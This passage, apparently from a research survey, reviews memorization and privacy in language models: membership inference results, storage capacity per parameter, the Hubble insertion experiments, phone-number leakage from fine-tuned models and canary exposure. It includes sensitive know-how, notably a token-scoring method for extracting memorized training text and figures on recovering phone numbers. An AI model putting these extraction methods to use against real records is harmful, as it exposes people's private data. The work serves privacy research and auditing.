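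Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tested whether the weak results came from the attacks or from the models. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on documents from C4. The largest model trained on about 50 million documents, or 20 billion tokens. For each experiment, they drew a pool of documents twice the size of the training set and trained every model on a random half, so members and non-members came from the same source and period.

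Adding reference models improved the attack with diminishing returns, and the researchers used 128 for most experiments. They first followed common practice and trained each model for one pass over its data, with about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models had larger training sets.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
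| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA did better than random guessing at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7 and did not consistently rise or fall with size. Hayes and colleagues did not determine why it dropped at 489 million parameters.

They then trained models of every size on the same number of documents, about 8.3 million. The share of members that the attack detected at a fixed false-positive rate rose steadily with model size, so the drop in the first experiment is unlikely to come from the design of the 489-million-parameter model. The claim that larger models are more vulnerable held when the amount of data stayed the same, but not when it grew with the model, as it usually does in practice.

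When only the amount of training data changed, the AUC for models with 140 million parameters peaked at 0.753 with about a million documents and was below 0.7 for both very small and very large training sets.

Repetition had a much larger effect. With 44-million-parameter models, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full training set and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although both models processed the same number of tokens. With a 140-million-parameter model and about 500,000 documents, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two, and the attack was almost perfect after 13. The AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size when models made one pass over the usual amount of data for their size, but not always when they had less data or were trained on it repeatedly. If developers repeat some of their data, the repeated part is likely to be more vulnerable.

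The AUC is also an average over all documents. Longer documents and those with more unusual words were easier to detect, so the average can understate the risk for a page that contains a rare name and address.

### How far to trust a single decision

Hayes and colleagues also tested whether chance differences in training alone change the attack's results. They trained 127 target models, each with 302 million parameters, on the same roughly 500,000 documents in different random orders, and attacked each with the same reference models. The average AUC was stable at about 0.75, but decisions about individual documents varied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. It classified these documents as members for about half of the models and as non-members for the rest, although every model had trained on them.

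At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections involved such documents. Hayes and colleagues argue that such a detection can be correct but unreliable as an inference, because a different random order could have reversed it.

This seems too pessimistic about positive results. Suppose the attack flags a document in half of the training runs that include it and in one in a thousand of those that do not. A flag is then strong evidence of membership, even though the attack would have missed the document in many other runs. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in what each model retained, since documents seen late in training were easier to detect than those seen early. The instability is a better reason to distrust negative results, because a clinic cannot conclude from one failed attack that its records were absent from the training set.

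The share of members among the tested texts matters at least as much. In a test of a 140-million-parameter model where half the documents were members, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest LiRA scores were members. A high score therefore raised the odds of membership from even to about 2.5 to 1. If only 1% of the documents had been members, evidence of the same strength would have given each high-scoring document only about a 2.4% chance of being a member.

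Jebreel et al. (2026) criticize evaluations of LiRA for assuming that half the records are members, when members are usually a small part of a larger population. They also object that researchers often set the decision threshold with labelled data from the target model, which a real attacker would seldom have.

### Membership without extraction

A successful membership attack may reveal little about extraction. Hayes and colleagues prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each of the same 1,000 documents and calculated the probability that it would generate the next 50. The highest probability was about 0.67%, for a member document. Someone would need about 450 attempts for a 95% chance of generating that suffix at least once. For most of the other documents, including most members, the probability was below 10⁻⁴³, so no realistic number of attempts would be enough.

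Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between vulnerability to membership inference and vulnerability to extraction. However, they tested a small model that was trained on its data only once and could reproduce almost none of the documents. With so few successful extractions, the experiment could hardly have shown a correlation. If a larger model is trained on some texts many times, those texts may well be easier both to detect and to extract.

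The result shows that membership inference can succeed on text that nobody could extract, so an audit of a clinic's records needs more than an extraction test. A successful membership attack on the novel would show that the developer had trained the model on the book, but not that readers could get any of it from the model.

An outsider can test whether a model was trained on a whole book by combining evidence from many passages. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) combine signals from individual paragraphs to test whole documents and datasets. They describe their results as the first successful membership inference on pretrained and fine-tuned language models.

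Pooling scores across paragraphs makes members easier to distinguish from non-members. If member paragraphs score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average than non-members, a single paragraph gives an AUC of only 0.58. Averaging 100 paragraphs with independent scores would increase the separation to 3 standard deviations, for an AUC of 0.98. Paragraphs of the same book are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Pooling also doesn't help in the resident's case, because the address appears in only one paragraph on one page.

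### Cheaper estimates for large models

Each reference model takes about as much computation to train as the model under test. This computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. By this measure, training the largest Gemma 3 model once, with 27 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens, takes about 18,000 times as much computation as training the largest model in Hayes and colleagues' study. Training 128 models of Gemma's size to audit one is infeasible, and frontier commercial models probably take even more computation, so researchers need substitutes.

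| Method | What it requires | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with similar unseen text | Suitable controls | The average effect for a kind of text, or strong evidence for one text | Controls may be easier or harder to predict |
| Compare checkpoints before and after training on a text | Saved checkpoints and the order of the training data | The average effect for a batch | Does not isolate one text |
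| Insert test texts at random before training | Control over the training run | The effect of a given number of copies | Covers only the inserted texts |
| Train small models with and without the text | Similar training data and moderate computation | The effect in small models | Individual results may not carry over |
| Influence functions | The weights and substantial computation | The effect of one text | Its assumptions do not hold for language models |

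Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a model's weights would change if the developer removed one training example. The method assumes the model has reached a minimum of a bowl-shaped loss function. Lesci and colleagues point out that language models typically do not meet these conditions, so the estimates can be badly biased.

They instead propose to use the checkpoints that developers save during training. A model's performance on a batch of text usually improves after it trains on the batch, but part of the improvement comes from everything else it learns in the meantime. To remove that part, they subtract the improvement on unseen text over the same period:

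effect = change on the training batch − change on unseen text

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −2.50 to −2.30 on the batch and from −2.55 to −2.40 on unseen text. The estimated effect of training on the batch is then 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05. The method assumes only that the two sets would have improved by the same amount on average if the model had trained on neither, so they need not be equally difficult.

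Lesci and colleagues applied this method to the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 unseen ones. Training on a batch had a stronger and more lasting effect in larger models, and the smallest retained no detectable effect. The effect weakened over the following 25,000 training steps and then leveled off. By the end of the first pass through the data, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recent ones had the strongest. Developers who want to train on a sensitive text but limit its memorization could therefore place it early in training.

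This method also measures the model the developer trained, whereas Zhang and colleagues average over many models, which shows what a training procedure tends to produce. The difference matters because Hayes and colleagues found that training on the same data in a different order can change which documents an attack detects. But the checkpoint method averages over a batch, so it would not reassure the resident.

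Small models are more useful for predicting broad patterns of memorization in larger models than for deciding whether a larger model memorized a particular text. In the Pythia family, how memorization changed during training in a 410-million-parameter model was a good guide to how it changed in the 12-billion-parameter model, but the two models did not necessarily memorize the same texts.

Outsiders usually have neither the checkpoints nor the training data, so they have to compare against unseen text. Ghosh and colleagues used a similar shortcut, replacing the retrained model's loss on each string with the loss on an unseen string of the same frequency. The error was small in their artificial languages, but two equally common web pages can differ greatly in difficulty. The shortcut is safest when the untrained result is close to zero for every suitable control, as it is for unlisted phone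 numbers.

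## Storage capacity and the effect of scale

The tests so far check whether a model memorized a certain text or kind of text. Morris and colleagues asked how much a model can memorize in total, in bits. We can compare that total with the size of the training set and predict what should happen as the model and its training set grow.

### Counting memorization in bits

A model that assigns probabilities to text can also compress it. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, encodes a text with probability P in about −log₂ P bits, so the code is shorter when the model predicts the text better.

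Morris and colleagues compare two code lengths for the same text, one from the model under study and one from a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of language. Unintended memorization is the number of bits that the model under study saves:

unintended memorization = code length under the reference − code length under the model

If the reference does better, they count zero instead of a negative number.

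In the opening section's example, training on a web page raised the probability of the home address from one in a trillion to one in ten million. If the reference also gives the address a probability of one in a trillion, encoding it takes 23 bits with the model instead of 40 with the reference, so the model has memorized 17 bits, even though an extraction test would find nothing. For a 50-token passage of the novel, suppose the reference needs 3 bits per token, or 150 bits. A model that generates the passage with a probability of 0.1% needs only 10 bits, so it has memorized 140.

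Measured memorization depends on the reference model's training data. A reference trained on a broad web collection was probably trained on many copies of the software licence, so it predicts the licence well and measured memorization is close to zero, as it should be. But its training data may also have included the novel. If the reference has memorized the same chapters, the model under study saves almost no bits by comparison, and the measure fails to detect the memorization that concerns the publisher. The reference for the novel should therefore be a model that was not trained on it.

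### Capacity on random strings

Morris and colleagues avoided having to choose a reference by training models on random strings. Each string has 64 tokens, drawn independently and with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a token therefore takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and encoding a string takes 704 bits. No string helps to predict another, so if a trained model can be used to encode the training strings in fewer bits, it must have memorized information about them.

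Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style models, with up to about 20 million parameters, on larger and larger sets of these strings. The models stored the small sets almost completely. Beyond a certain set size, the number of stored bits stopped rising, and they took this plateau as the model's capacity. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

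Training models with 32-bit rather than 16-bit weights doubled the space for each weight but raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

### Why other estimates differ

Other researchers have measured capacity with different material. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, used facts about invented people. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, used random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, in the form "Paris, capital of, France". Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained models to give an arbitrary one-token label to each four-token input.

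In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) again used random strings to test both whole models and LoRA adapters. LoRA adapters are small sets of extra weights that people train on top of a frozen model and often share as separate files.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random 64-token strings | 3.51–3.83 |
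| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random 64-token strings | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters only | Random 64-token strings | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts | 2.04–2.19 for larger datasets |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts about invented people | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | 0.785 |

Training time explains part of the spread. Basareh and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. The whole model that Tan and colleagues trained stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, when the figure was still rising slowly. In ordinary training, a model sees most web pages once or a few times, so these figures are better treated as upper limits than as predictions of how much it will store.

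Measured capacity also depends on the task. A model trained on random strings can be credited with up to 704 bits per string. Song and Ye's models had to tell thousands of similar inputs apart and were credited with only about 7 bits per correct label. They may have used more of their weights to recognize the inputs, although Song and Ye did not test this explanation.

The position of the trained weights can change the number of bits stored per parameter by half or more. Tan and colleagues found that adapters on the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter. Adapters of nearly equal size on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen model with random weights stored only 0.71, because the model's outputs could not favour one token strongly enough. Training one extra number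 that scaled those outputs raised the figure to 3.23.

Basareh and colleagues' main result seems to contradict the idea that models can store a fixed number of bits per parameter. They searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a given set of facts, measuring width as the length of the vector that represents each token. They tuned the training settings extensively and allowed up to 40,000 passes over the data. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, so capacity grew exponentially with width.

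The contradiction disappears once we count all the parameters. For 49,920 facts, the model needed only 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table, which holds a vector for every subject, object and relation. Those facts contain about 700,000 bits, or about 150 for each of the 4,617 parameters. A 32-bit parameter cannot hold 150 bits, so most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had 99% of the parameters. With the table included, the model stored about 2 bits per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found.

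Finally, what a model stores depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the training data for an adapter and compared two methods at the same capacity. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the given answers, stored 92% of the bits of two-digit secrets. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, stored none. It rewards the model for good answers among those it generates itself, and the model rarely or never generated the secrets, so it never received a reward for them.

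### Memorization in real text

Morris and colleagues then trained models on the 64-token web sequences described earlier. As the training set grew, total unintended memorization rose until the model was roughly full, then fell. Memorization per sequence was lower in larger training sets and higher in larger models.

With real text, total unintended memorization falls instead of staying at capacity because the model can also learn patterns that many sequences share. With random strings, a model can reduce its loss only by memorizing. Once the model can no longer store every sequence of real text, the shared patterns reduce its loss more than the details of any one sequence do. They also help with unseen text, so the bits they save do not count as unintended memorization. Loss on unseen text began to improve at about the point where the training set held more information than the model could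 store.

The 2025 version of the paper called this change "grokking", which usually means that a model first fits its training examples and only much later learns the general rule. The 2026 version, *How much can language models memorize?*, drops the word but keeps the finding and the estimate of 3.6 bits.

However, a model can generalize before it reaches its storage capacity. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around at a fixed prime as hours do on a clock. A short rule gives every answer. Some models learned the rule without memorizing the examples first, even though their estimated capacity was well above the size of the training set. Larger models memorized first and learned the rule later. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorizing the examples and learning the rule, in which larger models memorize a fixed dataset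 much faster.

They estimate how long memorizing takes from the fraction f of a model's capacity that the dataset would fill:

passes needed ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.11 f)

A dataset that would fill 40% of a model's capacity takes about 1,030 passes to memorize. In a model with twice the capacity, the same dataset fills 20% and takes about 110 passes. These models are tiny, and arithmetic has a much simpler rule than language, so the formula should not be applied to web text. But it suggests why a larger model might memorize more of the same data than a smaller one, long before either is full.

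### Predicting membership inference from dataset size

If a model spreads a limited capacity over more and more text, it should become harder to tell which texts it trained on. Morris and colleagues tested this with a simple attack that looks for low loss. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are members with the share of members flagged. In their test, 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect attack. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

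F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(1.13 − 33.1 × n/P)]

Here n is the number of 64-token training sequences, P is the number of parameters, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Capacity is proportional to P, so n/P measures the size of the dataset relative to capacity. The 2025 version inverts the ratio to capacity over dataset size. With its constants, this would make the attack more successful as the training set grew, contrary to the experimental results. The form given here reproduces the predictions Morris and colleagues made for their test models.

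For those tests, they trained two models at GPT-2 sizes, much larger than the ones used to fit the curve. They chose training sets for which the formula predicted an F1 score of 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55.

| Parameters | Training sequences | Tokens per parameter | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
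| 124 million | 13.6 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions are good at both ends of the curve but too high in the middle, by 9 points for the smaller model and 4 for the larger. The law therefore still held after a large increase in model size, but it has not been tested at the ratios of tokens to parameters that developers now use. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter, the formula predicts 0.5, which means the attack would do no better than guessing.

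That prediction covers one weak attack on short sequences with no duplicates. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 0.5001, yet the stronger attack that Hayes and colleagues used at that ratio did better than guessing at every model size. Their texts were whole documents, which are easier to detect than 64-token sequences. In the models that Wei and colleagues trained, membership attacks also worked better on texts with more copies. The law therefore gives good reason to expect that the average short sequence in a very large training set is hard to detect from its loss, but it gives no such assurance about a clinic's records if they appear many times.

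### A novel in an 8-billion-parameter model

A model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. If that capacity were spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, each token would get about 0.002 bits, and a 50-token passage would get about 0.1 bits. Those 0.1 bits would raise the passage's probability by about 7%, far too little to matter for extraction.

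But models do not store text evenly, so average memorization can approach zero while whole works are stored. Assume that a novel of 100,000 tokens takes 3 bits per token to encode without memorization. Storing all of it would take 300,000 bits, about 0.001% of the model's capacity, and a thousand such novels would take about 1%. The novel's 40 copies need no more room than one, since the model has to store the words only once. Storing the whole novel would raise average memorization by 0.00000002 bits per training token, which no sample could detect.

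The 3.6 figure comes from models hundreds of times smaller, so the calculation is an extrapolation. The largest base model that Tan and colleagues tested had 1.5 billion parameters, and its adapter stored 2 bits per trainable parameter after a fairly short training run, which is some evidence that the number does not fall sharply with size. The conclusion also doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the novel would take up only 0.01% of the model's capacity even if that capacity were a tenth of the estimate.

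A more serious objection is that ordinary training leaves little capacity for arbitrary details. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the memory available for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. Structured knowledge takes up much of the space, and training methods that discourage overfitting limit pure memorization further. If only a thousandth of the capacity were left for word-for-word storage, the model would have room for about 96 novels. This would greatly limit how much of the web a model could hold, but a publisher could not rely on it to keep one famous book from being memorized.

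Real models do store text this unevenly. By the same calculation, Llama 3.1 70B could hold an average of at most about 0.017 bits for each of its roughly 15 trillion training tokens. Yet Cooper and colleagues found that about two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* was above their memorization threshold in that model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, they varied the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens for the same model. The share they could extract from four books in its training data began to level off as prompts got longer. They could extract nothing at any prompt length from a fifth book, which was published after training.

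Small files can hold whole works too. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 550,000 parameters on a Qwen2.5 model, and it stored about 1.2 million bits of random text. That would be enough for four novels at 3 bits per token. If a company trains an adapter on clinical notes and shares the file, the file could be large enough to contain the notes.

### The Hubble models

Capacity limits how much a model can store in total, but we can't predict from it which texts the model will store. To find out how that depends on the number of copies of a text, the model's size and the training data, researchers need to control what goes into the training set. Wei and colleagues did this with the Hubble models by inserting the book passages, biographies and test questions introduced in the opening section.

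The main experiment has eight models, with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Each combination has one standard model and one trained with inserted texts. Wei and colleagues first removed documents that matched the texts they planned to insert, then randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert, from zero to 256. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

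Because the assignment was random, the model's performance on texts with zero copies shows how well it would have done on the others without training on them. The differences between groups therefore measure average counterfactual memorization without training hundreds of models. Few other experiments measure it in models this large.

Training on more data reduced memorization. The 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same inserted texts, but the texts' share of the larger training set was one-fifth as large. In the models trained on the larger set, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies on nearly all tasks. Increasing model size had the opposite effect. After training on 500 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same number of copies, and its memorization became measurable at fewer copies.

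The timing of the copies also mattered. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the texts during only part of the training. The final model had not memorized the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but it memorized more when they came in the last quarter than when they were spread over the whole run. Models may therefore forget texts they see only early in training, which agrees with what Lesci and colleagues found in the Pythia models.

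Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training set and placing it early. Dilution works only if the number of copies stays fixed, as it did in their experiment. A developer who collects five times as much of the web may also collect five times as many copies of a popular novel, in which case the novel's share of the training data does not fall. Dilution is more promising for rare personal data, such as a page with someone's home address, because the larger training set still contains only one copy.

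We also don't know how far the effect extends. The experiment compared only two dataset sizes, and the largest model saw about 63 tokens per parameter, a thirtieth of the ratio for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. We can reasonably expect further dilution to help, but any estimate of the benefit at that ratio is an extrapolation.

### What growth does to each measure

The next table separates growth in parameters from growth in data. In the data columns, the number of copies of the tested text is assumed to stay the same, except in the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 results, where it was not controlled.

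| Measure | More parameters | More data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoverable memorization, as a rate | Rises | Falls | Almost flat in larger Gemma 3 models, rises in OLMo 2 |
| Extractable memorization | Probably rises | Probably falls | Unknown |
| Counterfactual memorization | Rises | Falls | Unknown |
| Membership inference | Easier | Harder in large training sets | No consistent trend up to 1 billion parameters |
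| Unintended memorization, total | Limit rises in proportion | Rises, then falls | Limit rises with parameters |
| Unintended memorization, per token | Rises | Falls | Limit unchanged if both grow equally |

Carlini and colleagues found that discoverable memorization increased log-linearly with model size in models trained on the same data. Developers usually train larger models on more data. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters were trained on 4, 12 and 14 trillion tokens respectively, and Google DeepMind found only a marginal difference between their memorization rates. The effects of more parameters and more data may have roughly cancelled out, although Google DeepMind did not test this explanation in its report.

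In their Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2, Cooper and colleagues found more memorization in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion one, even after allowing for the larger model's better guessing. The parameters grew more than fourfold while the training data grew only from about 4 to 6 trillion tokens, so there was less dilution to offset the effect of model size. The two model families also differ in their data and tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

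There is less evidence on extractable memorization because measurements of it depend on the prompts and query budget as well as the model. No experiment described so far varies model size and dataset size separately while keeping the prompts and query budget fixed. The entries for changing only one of the two sizes are therefore inferred from the Hubble results. If a larger model is more likely to generate a text after a known prefix, it will probably also be more likely to generate it when prompted by someone who doesn't know the prefix. This need not hold for chat assistants, where a new safeguard can lower the extraction rate much more than a change in size can.

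The best evidence on how parameter count affects counterfactual memorization comes from the Hubble models and from Lesci and colleagues' results on Pythia. More training data can lower this measure in two ways. A given text becomes a smaller share of the data, so models trained on it remember it less. Models trained without the text also get better at predicting text in general, which further narrows the difference between the two groups of models for stock phrases, but hardly at all for an unlisted address.

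The membership law depends only on the ratio of data to capacity, so it predicts the same attack success rate if both double. Hayes and colleagues, who used a stronger attack, also found no consistent trend when data grew in proportion to model size, which gives some support to this part of the law. Applying either result to models with hundreds of billions of parameters means extrapolating by a factor of a hundred or more.

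### Rates, totals and single texts

A larger model can memorize more text in total even if its memorization rate is the same as a smaller model's, or lower. If the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models reproduced the same share of their training passages, the larger model would have memorized 3.5 times as many, because its training set was 3.5 times as large. Many of the extra passages might be copies of one another, so the number of distinct texts could grow more slowly. Developers could show how much it grows by reporting the number of distinct memorized passages along with the rate.

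Evidence from factual questions suggests that the total amount a model stores grows with its size, even for models well beyond the size range of the capacity experiments. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions, on subjects from famous to very obscure, about facts that a model cannot work out, such as the year a little-known institution was founded. Across 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose log-linearly with size. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

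Accuracy can rise log-linearly with the number of parameters even if capacity grows in proportion to it, because a few facts appear on the web very often and a great many appear rarely. Each step towards more obscure facts therefore takes several times as much storage as the one before.

Li also compared models of different ages and, after accounting for size, found no clear improvement in factual accuracy over time. Better training has made small models much better at reasoning, but apparently not at storing obscure facts. If this continues, a privacy auditor cannot infer from a small model's high benchmark scores that it has stored as much about individuals as a larger one. The test measures recall of facts in any wording, so it provides little evidence about verbatim recall of passages from a book.

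Some of the questions ask for a computer scientist's field and one verifiable detail, such as a paper title. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably answer them for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. A model is probably even less likely to recall a resident's address that appears on a single page, at least when asked directly. But this is only the typical case. A model may store one unusual page while missing thousands of similar ones, and neither the rate of memorization nor the total amount memorized would show that it had stored that page.

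To see whether scale has changed the risk for a particular kind of text, researchers should test the same passages in each model and report how many copies each training set contained. Random insertions like those in Hubble supply both the passages and the copy counts. Without such insertions, a lower memorization rate in a new model may mean that the model memorizes less, that its training set has fewer duplicates, or only that the sample came from a much larger collection.

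## Leakage of personal information

A language model can harm people's privacy in four ways, and no single measure detects all of them.

| Harm | Example | Measures that can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing that a person's data was used | An outsider works out that an addiction clinic trained a model on a particular patient's record | Membership inference |
| Revealing what a record contains | The model outputs the patient's notes | Discoverable and extractable memorization |
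| Linking a fact to a named person | A stranger asks where the resident lives, and the model gives the address in a new sentence | Extraction tests that score only the fact, and counterfactual influence |
| Inferring a fact that was never in the data | The model guesses a writer's illness from their posts | None |

Memorization measures exclude inference by design. A matched comparison, for example, discounts whatever the model could predict without training on the text. To measure inference, a researcher would check how often the model guesses correctly about people who do not appear in its training data.

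A test of whether a model links a person to a fact needs to compare that person's name with other names. Suppose a model is given the prompt "[name] lives in" with a resident's real name, and it assigns the right town a probability of 30%. If the average probability for that town is 28% with other people's names, the prediction mostly reflects how many people live there. If the average is 0.1%, the model has probably linked the town to the resident. The other names should be similar to the resident's, because a surname can itself suggest a region. Tiwari and colleagues use a similar ratio, but with random prefixes instead of other names. They intend it for auditing known pairs of prefix and suffix, and it sets no limit on what an attacker could extract.

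### Rare records and repeated ones

An average rate of discoverable memorization mostly reflects text with many copies, as the software licence example showed, so leaking one rare record hardly changes it. One way to focus on rare text is to measure k-eidetic memorization, which covers only extractable text that appears in at most k training documents. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) explain in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* that memorizing a name and phone number from one or two documents is more worrying than memorizing a word that appears everywhere.

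Widely copied personal data can also do harm. Dozens of people-search sites may list the same address, and dozens of newspapers may reprint the same false accusation. A model is more likely to reproduce such text than a record that appears once, and it may keep doing so after the websites have removed the text. An auditor who looks only at rare text would miss these cases. The number of copies helps predict whether a model will output a text, but not how much the output would hurt someone.

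### Phone numbers in fine-tuned models

Al Sahili and colleagues measured how repetition affects the leakage of phone numbers. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 emails that contained a phone number. Half of those 2,000 appeared once, and the rest appeared two to five times. They then prompted each model with the text before the number, used greedy decoding, and counted a success only if every digit was correct.

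| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker could also use the probability that the model gave to its answer to judge which numbers were likely to be correct. This probability separated correct numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91 for both models.

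These rates are far higher than we should expect for a phone number on the open web, because 16,500 emails are a tiny training set compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a large base model. They are more relevant to a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' emails. Even then, the attacker would need the text that precedes the number, which a former employee might have but a stranger would not. Some successes may also not be due to fine-tuning, because the Enron emails are public and the models may have seen some of the numbers before, or because the number may already appear earlier in the email. Running the same test on emails left out of fine-tuning would show how many successes have these other causes.

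### Using membership inference to extract more

Hayes and colleagues found that membership attacks can succeed on documents that nobody could extract. Two recent papers test whether attackers can use signs of membership to improve extraction.

In a second experiment, Al Sahili and colleagues used 1,000 passages that each appear once in the Pile. They prompted GPT-Neo 1.3B with the first 50 tokens of each passage, generated 20 candidate suffixes, and tested several membership scores for choosing among them. Choosing the most probable candidate gave the true suffix for 50.8% of passages. The best membership score raised this to only 51.0%.

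Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether the chosen candidate was correct. The best score compares how well the model predicts the suffix with and without the prefix. With a threshold that accepted 5% of wrong candidates, it accepted 41% of correct ones. About half the candidates were correct, so about 89% of those accepted were correct. But the passages came from a benchmark of text chosen to be fairly easy to extract. If only 1% of the candidates had been correct, the same test would have accepted about twelve wrong ones for each correct one.

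Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, use membership signals earlier, while the model is generating the text. Their method is meant for passages like B in the opening section, which greedy decoding gets wrong at a single token. At each position, they take the model's 20 most probable tokens and score each one by comparing its probability with the probability from a much smaller reference model:

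score = 2 × P(target model) / (1.5 × P(reference model) + 0.5)

In passage B, the target model gives the wrong token a probability of 0.5 and the correct one 0.4. Suppose the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.05. The wrong token then scores 0.91 and the correct one 1.39, so the method selects the correct token. The target model gave the wrong token a higher probability mostly because of general knowledge of language, which the reference model shares.

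Chen and Shokri tested Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on 7,000 training sequences, using the last ten tokens of each sequence as the suffix.

| Suffix tokens that were not the model's first choice | Suffixes recovered, by model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.9–87.5% |
| 1 | 4.9–9.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–0.8% |

Greedy decoding recovers every suffix in the first row and none in the others. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the new method recovers some suffixes that greedy decoding misses and misses others that greedy decoding recovers, with each group making up roughly 1% of all sequences. An attacker would therefore do better to use both methods, but would have to choose between two answers whenever they differ.

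The experiment is good evidence that a greedy test misses some text an attacker could get, but weak evidence for Chen and Shokri's broader claim that the model has partly memorized about 90% of the training sequences. They count a sequence as partly memorized if greedy decoding gets at least one token wrong, which would also be true of most text the model has never seen. Ten-token suffixes are often easy to guess, and the test had no unseen text for comparison. The sequences contained no sensitive information. A provider can block the method by returning only text, without token probabilities, although an attacker could still sample repeatedly.

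### Canary exposure

Researchers who control the training run can avoid the problem of predictable text by planting secrets that nobody could guess. Nicholas Carlini and others introduced a measure based on this idea, called exposure, in 2019. They insert a random secret, known as a canary, into the training data, such as a sentence that gives a six-digit access code. After training, they rank all possible codes by the probability that the model gives them. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026), in *Secrets Everywhere*, give the formula as

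exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a million six-digit codes, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9.

| Rank of the true code | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 |

If the correct code has a rank of 1,000, someone who tries the codes in the model's order will find it on attempt 1,000, whereas random guessing would take about 500,000 attempts on average.

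Exposure is −log₂ p, where p is the p-value from a matched comparison. The other 999,999 codes serve as controls, and p is the true code's rank divided by the number of codes. The controls are ideal because the researchers chose the true code at random. Without memorization, an exposure of 10 bits or more would occur in only about one in 1,000 trials.

A secret with high exposure may still be hard to extract by sampling. If the model gives the true code a probability of 0.1% and every other code about one in a million, exposure is at its maximum, but the code appears only about once in 1,000 outputs. An attacker who can read token probabilities could instead score all the codes and choose the most probable one.

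### Memorized journeys

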